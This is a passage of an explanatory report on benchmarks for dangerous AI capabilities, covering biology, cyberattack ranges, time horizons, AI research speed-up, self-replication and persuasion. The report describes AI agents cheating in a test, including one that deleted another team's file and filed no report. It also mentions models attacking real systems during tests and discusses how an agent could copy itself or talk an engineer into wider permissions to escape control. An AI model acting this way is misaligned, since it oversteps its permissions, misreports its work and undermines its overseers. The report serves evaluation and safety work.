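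BioSecBench-Function, from the company LatchBio, can still measure substantial improvement, since the strongest of 22 combinations of model and software passed only about half of its 111 tasks. The tasks are built from published data and test whether an agent could help characterise a new threat during an outbreak, so a high score would be welcome to defenders as well as worrying.

Another RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), offers a way to decide which tasks are still worth running. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. In a common version, a model's chance of success on a task is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). Two models with abilities of 1 and 2 would succeed 98% and 99% of the time on a task with difficulty −3, so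 that task barely distinguishes them. A task with difficulty 1.5 distinguishes them better, because they would succeed 38% and 62% of the time.

Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks had become uninformative in this way. A smaller group of hard tasks still separated the models, and recent gains were concentrated in hard tasks that may matter for real-world risk. An average over a whole benchmark can hide these gains because scores on the easy tasks barely change. A tester short of time could drop the easy tasks and run the hard ones more times.

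### Chemistry

Chemistry has fewer public tests, and they are less informative. The usual one is the chemistry part of WMDP, which has 408 multiple-choice questions. Reflection AI's report gives no human baseline for it. The 13 open-weight models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. GLM-5.3 scored highest, and Beam scored 62.4%.

Those scores may understate the models' capabilities. Reflection AI followed the benchmark's standard method, which compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the letters A to D immediately after the question. The model does not reason before answering, and reasoning is where recent models have improved most.

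Reflection AI concluded, partly from Beam's WMDP score and partly from outside evaluations, that the model's chemical knowledge stays at the level of publicly available science. The score can't show that Beam's knowledge stops there, because WMDP leaves out the sensitive material on which a much more knowledgeable model would do better.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the Shanghai lab's 2025 report, also tests hazardous chemical knowledge and records whether models refuse inappropriate requests. Neither test resembles VCT, which has practical problems written by specialists and a baseline from people working in their own fields. Developers therefore depend more on expert judgement for the practical stages of a chemical threat model, as in the sessions where Anthropic's chemists disagreed about Mythos 5.1.

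### Does answering questions amount to skill?

The main objection to all these question sets is that making a virus takes more than answering questions. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words, such as how healthy cells look or how firmly to handle a sample. A VCT question also leaves out part of the task, because an expert has already noticed the problem and described it clearly. A novice might not notice it until weeks later, or might describe the wrong thing.

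SecureBio replies that much of the tacit knowledge lies in troubleshooting. Its virologists wrote about the problems they thought a person without an experienced guide was most likely to fail at, often with a photograph of the result. SecureBio also argues that novices who don't know what to ask can use manuals, tutorials and the same AI models to reach the point where they get stuck.

The reply is convincing about advice but much less convincing about manual skill and observation. VCT shows that models now have knowledge people used to exchange in laboratory meetings, but it can't show that a beginner will recognise when to ask for help or carry out the answer properly. In the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues asked people to forecast, novices with mid-2025 models did not do much better than those without, as they should have if tacit skill were mostly a matter of good advice.

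Automation might eventually weaken the objection. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write the code for a real laboratory robot, using photographs of the equipment and a kit supplier's instructions. A person set up the robot and passed any error messages back to the model. The robot did the work that would normally require a trained person, and the DNA came out correctly in all three experiments. This was a standard procedure with a commercial kit in a working laboratory, which is far from making a weapon.

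For now, testers can treat a low VCT score as evidence that a model would give poor advice, and a high score as a reason to run tests with human participants.

### Keeping the questions private

Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe MBCT, HPCT and WCB as non-public, and Liu and colleagues withheld the prompt for Screening Evasion. One reason for secrecy is that some questions could help an attacker. Another is to avoid contamination. Anyone has been able to download WMDP since 2024, so a high score on it may partly reflect memorized answers.

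Li and colleagues published WMDP because they thought private tests held back research on measuring and reducing misuse, and that each covered only a few routes to harm. Outsiders also can't check private tests for ambiguous questions or wrong answers, which matters more now that models sometimes disagree with the answer key. One organisation, SecureBio, writes many of the field's main tests, runs them on unreleased models and reports the results.

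SecureBio has made it easier to check benchmark scores, but not to check the questions. It shares question sets with developers, so Reflection AI could run them itself and publish the scores. SecureBio also has a public dashboard of results for models from nine companies, all run with identical settings.

An independent group, such as a government institute, could check a test's answers without publishing them by having its own specialists answer a random sample of the questions under a confidentiality agreement. The sample wouldn't have to be large. If 5% of the test's answers were wrong, a sample of 50 questions would have a 92% chance of including at least one wrong answer.

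## Choosing benchmarks for cyberattack capability

Testers can measure cyberattack skills more directly than biological ones, because they can let a model attack practice computers and see whether it succeeds. However, these computers are usually simpler than real targets. The easiest benchmarks to build are isolated puzzles. More realistic tests use known flaws in real software, and the most realistic use simulated company networks, which can take months to build.

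### Puzzles

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 puzzles from four professional capture-the-flag competitions. An agent gets a description, some files and a computer with standard security tools, and it succeeds if it submits the hidden text. The benchmark measures a puzzle's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, none of the eight models tested in 2024 solved a puzzle that had taken people more than 11 minutes.

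Scores rose quickly after that. In later tests by CAISI, DeepSeek R1 scored 16.7% on Cybench and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. AISI has its own suite of 96 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could do apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and in 2025 began completing expert-level ones, which typically require at least ten years' experience. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was succeeding on 73% of the expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

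Puzzles saturate partly because of their design. Each usually tests one skill in a self-contained setting, and the player knows that a solution exists. A real attacker has to work out where to look, and there may be nothing to find. A computer can also check an answer instantly against the hidden text, so puzzles are convenient for training models as well as testing them. Amin Karbasi, the chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it.

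A puzzle set is still useful for screening a small or old model. If the model fails the easy puzzles after testers have seriously tried to elicit its best performance, they have little reason to spend weeks testing it on a simulated network.

### Known flaws in real software

CVE-Bench, published in 2025, has 40 tasks based on known flaws in real web applications. An agent succeeds if it causes one of several kinds of damage, such as reading private files. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek R1 scored 26.7%, GPT-5 65.6% and Claude Opus 4 66.7%. Opus 4 had scored only 46.9% on Cybench, far behind GPT-5, so a tester who had run only Cybench's puzzles would have thought it a much weaker attacker than GPT-5.

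*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger set, with 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. The agent reads a description of a flaw and the code that contains it, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Software then runs the input on the program as it was before and after the developers fixed the flaw. The agent succeeds only if the old version crashes and the repaired one does not, so an unrelated crash does not count. An earlier study found that human experts took about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

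The first CyberGym scores were low. GPT-5 reached 22.0% when it could reason at length before acting, but only 7.7% when it could not, so testers need to report this setting along with the score. CyberGym is also narrower than its size suggests, because it covers only memory-handling errors, mostly in C and C++ code. These errors are common and dangerous, but a gang attacking a hospital might get in through a badly configured server instead.

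ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine to measure how far an agent gets from triggering a flaw to taking over a computer. It awards partial credit for each stage, which can make the overall score misleading. For a threat model in which the attacker needs full control of the target, the relevant measure is the number of tasks on which a model achieves it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% without taking full control on any of the 41 tasks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and took full control on an average of 20 tasks.

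Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score. It scored 39.0% on OpenAI's replacement set of newer flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post on OpenAI's figures. Some of that drop may be due to contamination and some to the newer flaws being harder. A tester could separate the two effects by running both sets on an older model whose training data contains neither set of answers.

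### Finding new flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 flaws for which companies had offered rewards of $10 to $30,485. Agents had to find a flaw, exploit one they had been told about, or repair it. In the first tests, the best agents repaired 90% of the flaws and exploited 67.5%, but found no more than 12.5%. The rewards give a rough idea of the economic value of each success, but they reflect what a company will pay for a report, and the damage from an attack could be far greater.

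Finding flaws was therefore the weak point in 2025, and it matters a great deal in a threat model because defenders can't fix a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Tests with planted flaws are a poor guide to this skill. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which nine frontier models all scored near the maximum on a planted flaw but zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library.

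Irregular built FrontierCyber to measure the harder skill. Agents attack real software and hardware in which nobody has planted anything, and depending on the challenge they may have to discover a new flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
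| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra improved at every level except the highest. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels do not match how difficult the challenges are for models. This makes the elite score harder to interpret. A future model might solve some elite challenges before it has mastered the medium ones, so the lower levels are not a reliable early warning.

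### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must carry out a whole attack, with each step depending on the ones before. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and succeeds if it reaches sensitive data in a protected database.

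Testers also record how far an agent gets when it fails. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes grouping the steps into nine milestones and allowing up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words that the model reads or writes) per run. Models keep making progress as they use more tokens, so an attacker with more money than the tester could expect a better result.

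In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. By July, the best models were completing it in six or seven. AISI then built harder ranges. Some have ordinary protections such as antivirus software, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. The hardest, Zero Energy, follows many of the practices security experts recommend, and its designers left no route open on purpose.

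AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models broke in on every completed run. The Decoder covered the results on an industrial range called Cooling Tower, and Martin (2026) covered the results on the two Doing Life ranges in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

| Range | What it simulates | Completed attacks |
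|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company | Mythos Preview 3 of 10; best models by July 2026, 7 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Mythos Preview none at first; a newer version 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | A small company with basic protections | Kimi K3.1 Pro 3 of 10; Claude Mythos 5 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | A harder version of the same network | Kimi K3.1 Pro one; Mythos 5 none |
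| Zero Energy | A company that follows much of the standard security advice | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

With so few runs, small differences could easily be due to chance. A model that completes three attacks in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead over Mythos 5 on Doing Life may be luck. The Zero Energy result is much clearer, because even a model with a true success rate of 78% would have only a 5% chance of completing all 12 runs.

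Zero Energy took five months to build, and the models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to last much longer. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that this model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both costs fall in Zhang's lowest tier for an attacker's budget, under $1,000, so a threat model can no longer assume that cost would stop a small gang from attempting such an attack. The safeguards were off in these tests, so a gang using the public version would first have to get past them.

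AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's ranges before. This is more worrying than the score alone because a model that only reused familiar tools might get stuck on an unfamiliar network.

### What the ranges leave out

None of these ranges has human defenders. In The Last Ones, an agent could also set off any number of alarms without consequences, whereas a real company's security team might notice and shut the attacker out. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of ending the attack this way, a model that made no other mistakes would complete it only 19% of the time (0.95^32). AISI said its results on the newer ranges do not necessarily show that a model could compromise a well-defended network.

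*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, includes defences on individual machines. Agents sometimes got past these defences, but they left warning signs that a security team could have spotted. They also missed possible ways in, and their results varied a lot from run to run. These findings date from June, before Astra. A stronger model may leave fewer signs or finish before anyone reacts.

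The missing defenders matter less when the victim is a small organisation, since many of these have nobody watching their networks at night. The joint British and American assessment concluded that even Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help once it had access. For the hospital in the ransomware example, a tester would need to know how quickly staff respond to an alarm, then end any run in which the agent sets off an alarm and doesn't finish within that time.

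The Last Ones leaves out much of the work of getting into a network because agents start inside it. Reconnaissance, often a bottleneck, requires a separate test. A cyber range also measures what a model can do on its own, so it doesn't show how much the model would help a gang.

Testers could put human defenders into a range, as in the student contests Anthropic mentions, where teams protect vulnerable networks from live attackers. The results would be more realistic but harder to compare, because defenders get tired and learn from earlier rounds. A reasonable compromise would be to run most tests without human defenders and add a few with them for models that complete the range reliably.

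### Paying for harder tests

Realistic tests are expensive to make. Chris Canal told Axios in July 2026 that the unpublished flaws for the "hard mode" benchmark EquiStamp's client wanted would cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. At that price, a set of flaws as large as ExploitBench's would cost $2 million to $4 million before any testing, roughly ten to twenty times the cost of WMDP.

Such a benchmark could also stop being useful quickly. Once someone reports a flaw, it loses most of its value as a secret test. If the tester keeps the flaw secret instead, everyone who uses the software stays exposed, and a model that has seen the flaw in a test could reveal it elsewhere.

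One frontier AI company dismissed Canal's concern, saying its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheap, but the systems there belong to other people, and several models have already attacked real systems during tests. OpenAI uses recently disclosed flaws, which also costs much less, but testers have to keep replacing them. Attacking copies of real software on isolated machines, as in FrontierCyber, avoids both the purchase and the danger to outsiders, but testers have to decide in advance how they will report whatever the model finds.

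### How far behind are open-weight models?

Since nobody can monitor or withdraw open weights, AISI wanted to know how soon the abilities of the best closed models become available to everyone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

For each open model, AISI looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates. It tested each model on 70 of its short tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ran The Last Ones ten times per model. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February. On the ranges, it matched Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier, in November 2025.

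AISI considers the estimate from the ranges weaker because it had fewer of them. When a model gets stuck partway through a network, testers also can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or is bad at long tasks in general. The true gap may be slightly shorter than either figure, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

In July, it was unclear whether open models would catch up with the large advance that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. The Chinese company Moonshot released the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new cyber ranges, so the gap between open and closed models had broadly held.

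A lag of a few months between models can mean a small difference in ability when progress is slow and a very large one after a jump. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into Zero Energy, while both Astra models did so every time. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

### Removing hacking skills from an open model

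Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to make the model less dangerous. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the released model solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

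The measure doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but the released version was still far more capable than its predecessor. This is likely because attacking software draws heavily on general skill in programming and reasoning, which Moonshot was trying to improve. An attacker could also use another model, such as DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot.

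AISI's December tests suggest that plenty of ability remained after the cuts. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks, even without modification or a jailbreak. Each successful attack cost about $42.

### More attack or more defence

Defenders need many of the skills that these benchmarks measure. While testing CyberGym, and in a wider search afterwards, Wang and colleagues' agents found 34 previously unreported flaws and 18 incomplete fixes. The researchers told the software's maintainers, so in this case the agents' ability to break software made it safer.

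*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) adds repair to the original benchmark to test whether an agent can both find a flaw and fix it. Using it alongside attack tests tells testers more about what a model can do, but even a perfect repair score doesn't mean that defenders will win. A software company can write a fix in an hour, but a hospital might still take weeks to install it because it can't easily shut down machines its doctors are using.

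The original CyberGym has a setting useful for studying this delay, in which the agent sees the fix as well as the flawed code, much as an attacker does after a company has published an update. If a model does well in this setting, faster repairs will help only the organisations that install them quickly. For the hospital, a tester should compare the time the model needs to produce a working attack with the time the hospital usually takes to install an update.

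## Choosing benchmarks for autonomous work, AI research and manipulation

Some severe harms need no human attacker. A model might get around its developer's controls, or speed up AI research until nobody could properly check the new models, and either could happen inside the company before a release. METR studies long tasks and AI research for this reason. It wants better predictors of abilities that could lead to loss of control, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a category for AI self-improvement, with its own tests for the High threshold, alongside the categories for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry.

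### Time horizons

A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to express what models can do in human terms.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

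*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's estimates for the best public models of early 2026, which are about 12 hours for the 50% horizon and 1.5 hours for the 80% horizon. The curve fits both points if *k* is 2/3, and it then predicts 72% success on three-hour tasks, 39% on 24-hour tasks and 28% on 48-hour tasks. An employer would probably care most about the 80% horizon, but a 28% chance of success might be enough for an agent trying to escape its developer's control.

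Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours. Its chance of success also varies between 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When GPT-5's horizon was two hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

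Time horizons have grown quickly. The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the last, which Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
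| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using its revised set of tasks, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days.

The last row of the table shows that the method is reaching its limits. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails, and they are running out of them. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. Timing three experts on a single 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and failed attempts don't count towards the average. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements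 above 16 hours were unreliable when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

Other researchers' checks of the method's assumptions give more reason to trust the trend than any single model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% however he treated the human times. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take two minutes. A model's horizon can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

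It is less clear how far the trend applies outside the test. METR's tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR (2026) pointed out in January that none of them involves interacting with a person. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from newer models' scores on a general index with those OpenAI and Google had measured on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's comparison challenges the extrapolation more than METR's measurements, but people who cite time horizons often mean the extrapolation.

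The time horizon isn't tied to a particular threat model, because a number of hours doesn't identify any dangerous task. In pre-deployment testing, it serves as a general warning. If a new model's horizon is well above its predecessor's, testers should rerun the more specific tests rather than assume that the old results still hold.

### Research engineering

AI research has a clearer threat model. A model that can do the work of a developer's research staff helps build a better model, which does the work faster, until safety testing and outside oversight can't keep up.

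METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, tests the engineering part of AI research. It has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as speeding up a program that fine-tunes a language model. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview worked on the same problems. On each problem, the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, so an attempt can earn partial credit or score above 1.

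Whether the AI agents or the human experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours in total per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, split across several attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents could try out ideas more than ten times as fast as people, but they gained less from extra time.

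RE-Bench's problems later became part of the task set METR uses to measure time horizons. They are now too short to find the upper limit of the best models' abilities, since their time budgets stop at eight hours (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper bound on the model's abilities.

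METR's own tests had become supporting evidence by September, when it assessed Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on what it knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR had ten business days with the model and used a few newer tasks, including Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, in which it competes under tight limits to train a small language model quickly.

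METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, largely because of Mythos 5.2's result on the speedrun. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this. Anthropic could review and edit the published summaries of these assessments before METR approved the final text.

Models are weaker where research calls for judgement. In an open-ended project, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the newer tests. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them clearly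 useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. As with hacking puzzles, developers can train models on whatever a computer can mark, so a high speedrun score is little evidence that the model would choose a good problem to work on. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

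METR has also tried to measure how much AI speeds up research itself. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people worked for eight hours on making a fine-tuning program faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A whole project would speed up less. If half of a researcher's time goes on this kind of work and the rest doesn't change, the project would be only about 1.3 times as fast.

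METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a whole company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. This assessment bears on the threat model far more directly than a benchmark does, but it is much harder to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

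### Copying itself

An agent that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there would be hard to shut down. AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, breaks this threat into four parts: getting the model's weights, obtaining money and computing power, installing a working copy, and keeping it running. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups. AISI tested the parts separately, so no agent had to carry out the whole sequence.

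Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups. It reached that level in nine groups on the hardest version of the tasks. Models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled with the identity checks that some companies require and with setting up copies that would last.

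If the attempts are independent, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten corresponds to a 6.7% chance on each attempt. A model at exactly that level on all four parts would complete the whole sequence in about one of every 50,000 runs if it had one attempt at each part, and in about 6% of runs if it had ten. The developer's monitoring therefore matters as much as the model's skill, because an agent that is caught on its first failure doesn't get the other nine attempts.

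RepliBench has the clearest threat model in this area, since each group of tasks corresponds to something an agent would have to do to replicate itself. Its published scores are of little use for judging current models, which are far more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but testers can still use its list of steps. It also does not test whether a model would try to replicate. The 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* comes closer to testing this by putting agents in escape scenarios and looking for behaviour aimed at survival or acquiring resources.

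### Persuasion and manipulation

AISI also led the largest experiments on persuasion, which later appeared in *Science*. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 models argued with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after. The researchers varied the model's size, whether it had extra training in persuasion, the strategy in its prompt, and whether it had personal information about the participant.

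Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. These percentages compare one version of a model with another. Using larger models or personal information made less difference. In absolute terms, the most persuasive combination moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and those who initially disagreed by about 26.

The models persuaded mostly by producing a lot of relevant information quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. Testing with a plain prompt will therefore understate what a determined campaign could achieve, particularly one that can further train an open-weight model.

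*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI not only with ordinary people but also with the top performers in a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive in written conversation, but it wouldn't necessarily be in person, or with someone who had no interest in talking.

Neither study has a clear threat model for severe harm. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for conversations, so the attacker is realistic. But to steal an election, an attacker who can change survey answers would still have to reach enough people, hold their attention and outdo rival campaigns, and the experiments test none of this. They also measure persuasion, which can be honest, whereas manipulation relies on deception or on exploiting someone's weaknesses. The drop in accuracy is their best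 evidence about manipulation.

A model might also use persuasion for its own ends, for example by talking an engineer into giving it wider permissions. Changing a stranger's opinion on tax policy is weak evidence that a model could do this. A better test would count how often the model persuaded people who had been trained to refuse such requests.

### What models do when they could cheat

The tests above mostly measure ability. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which also tests behaviour. In its cheating test, 20 models worked through 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

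| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Ability doesn't determine these rates, since some of the most capable models cheated least. Small differences in the table mean little, because the range for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

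Cheating rates from different testers aren't comparable. AISI counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the task's permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI detects cheating with an AI monitor that may miss cases, so it treats its rates as lower bounds. Such cheating can inflate capability scores.

The threat model behind the cheating test is loose. Deleting a colleague's file is a nuisance, and the case for worrying about it rests on the idea that the habit carries over to situations where more is at stake. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes this idea. Faisal cites some evidence for it from research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

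Even the lowest rate could matter at scale. If a company's agents carried out a million tasks a day and cheated on 0.8% of them, there would be 8,000 cases a day, most of them trivial. To find out how many would be serious, a tester could run similar scenarios in a copy of the developer's own systems, using tasks that are quickest to finish by switching off monitoring or using someone else's password.

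## Running a capability test soundly and safely

Testers can get a wrong answer from a good benchmark, and in 2026 several tests of hacking ability also reached real companies and people. Two new sets of guidance deal mainly with the first problem. NIST issued a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed with *Best Practice*, which draws on the NIST draft and addresses outside testers who use existing benchmarks with automatic marking. It doesn't cover tests of agents, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them too.

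### From an objective to a protocol

Testers start by writing down why they are running the test. In the hospital ransomware example, they might want to know whether a model could carry out the attack for a small gang. Someone who only wants to know whether a new model is better than the last one needs a different and probably cheaper test.

They then define exactly what they will measure, which the guidance calls the measurement construct. "Hacking skill" is too broad, but "getting from outside a simulated hospital network to a marked file within 24 hours without setting off an alarm" is specific enough to test and makes clear that the result won't cover other skills, such as negotiating a ransom. If the construct has several parts, testers should measure each one. An agent that fails on the hospital network might be bad at breaking in or bad at staying unnoticed, and a single pass rate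 won't show which.

The next step is to check construct validity, which is whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. The International Network recommends reading some of the questions instead of relying on the benchmark's description. Testers should also record whether the benchmark measures the construct directly or is only related to it. Cybench's puzzles are only related to the hospital attack, while a cyber range comes much closer to measuring it directly. Automatic marking can distort the choice of benchmark, because testers are tempted to measure whatever a computer can mark.

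The protocol covers the test's tasks, prompts, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and scoring rules. The network considers it best practice to preregister the protocol. In its version, testers write and approve the planned experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work with the model. This is especially useful for outside testers, who may have only a few days with the model.

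### Treating models alike or getting the best from each

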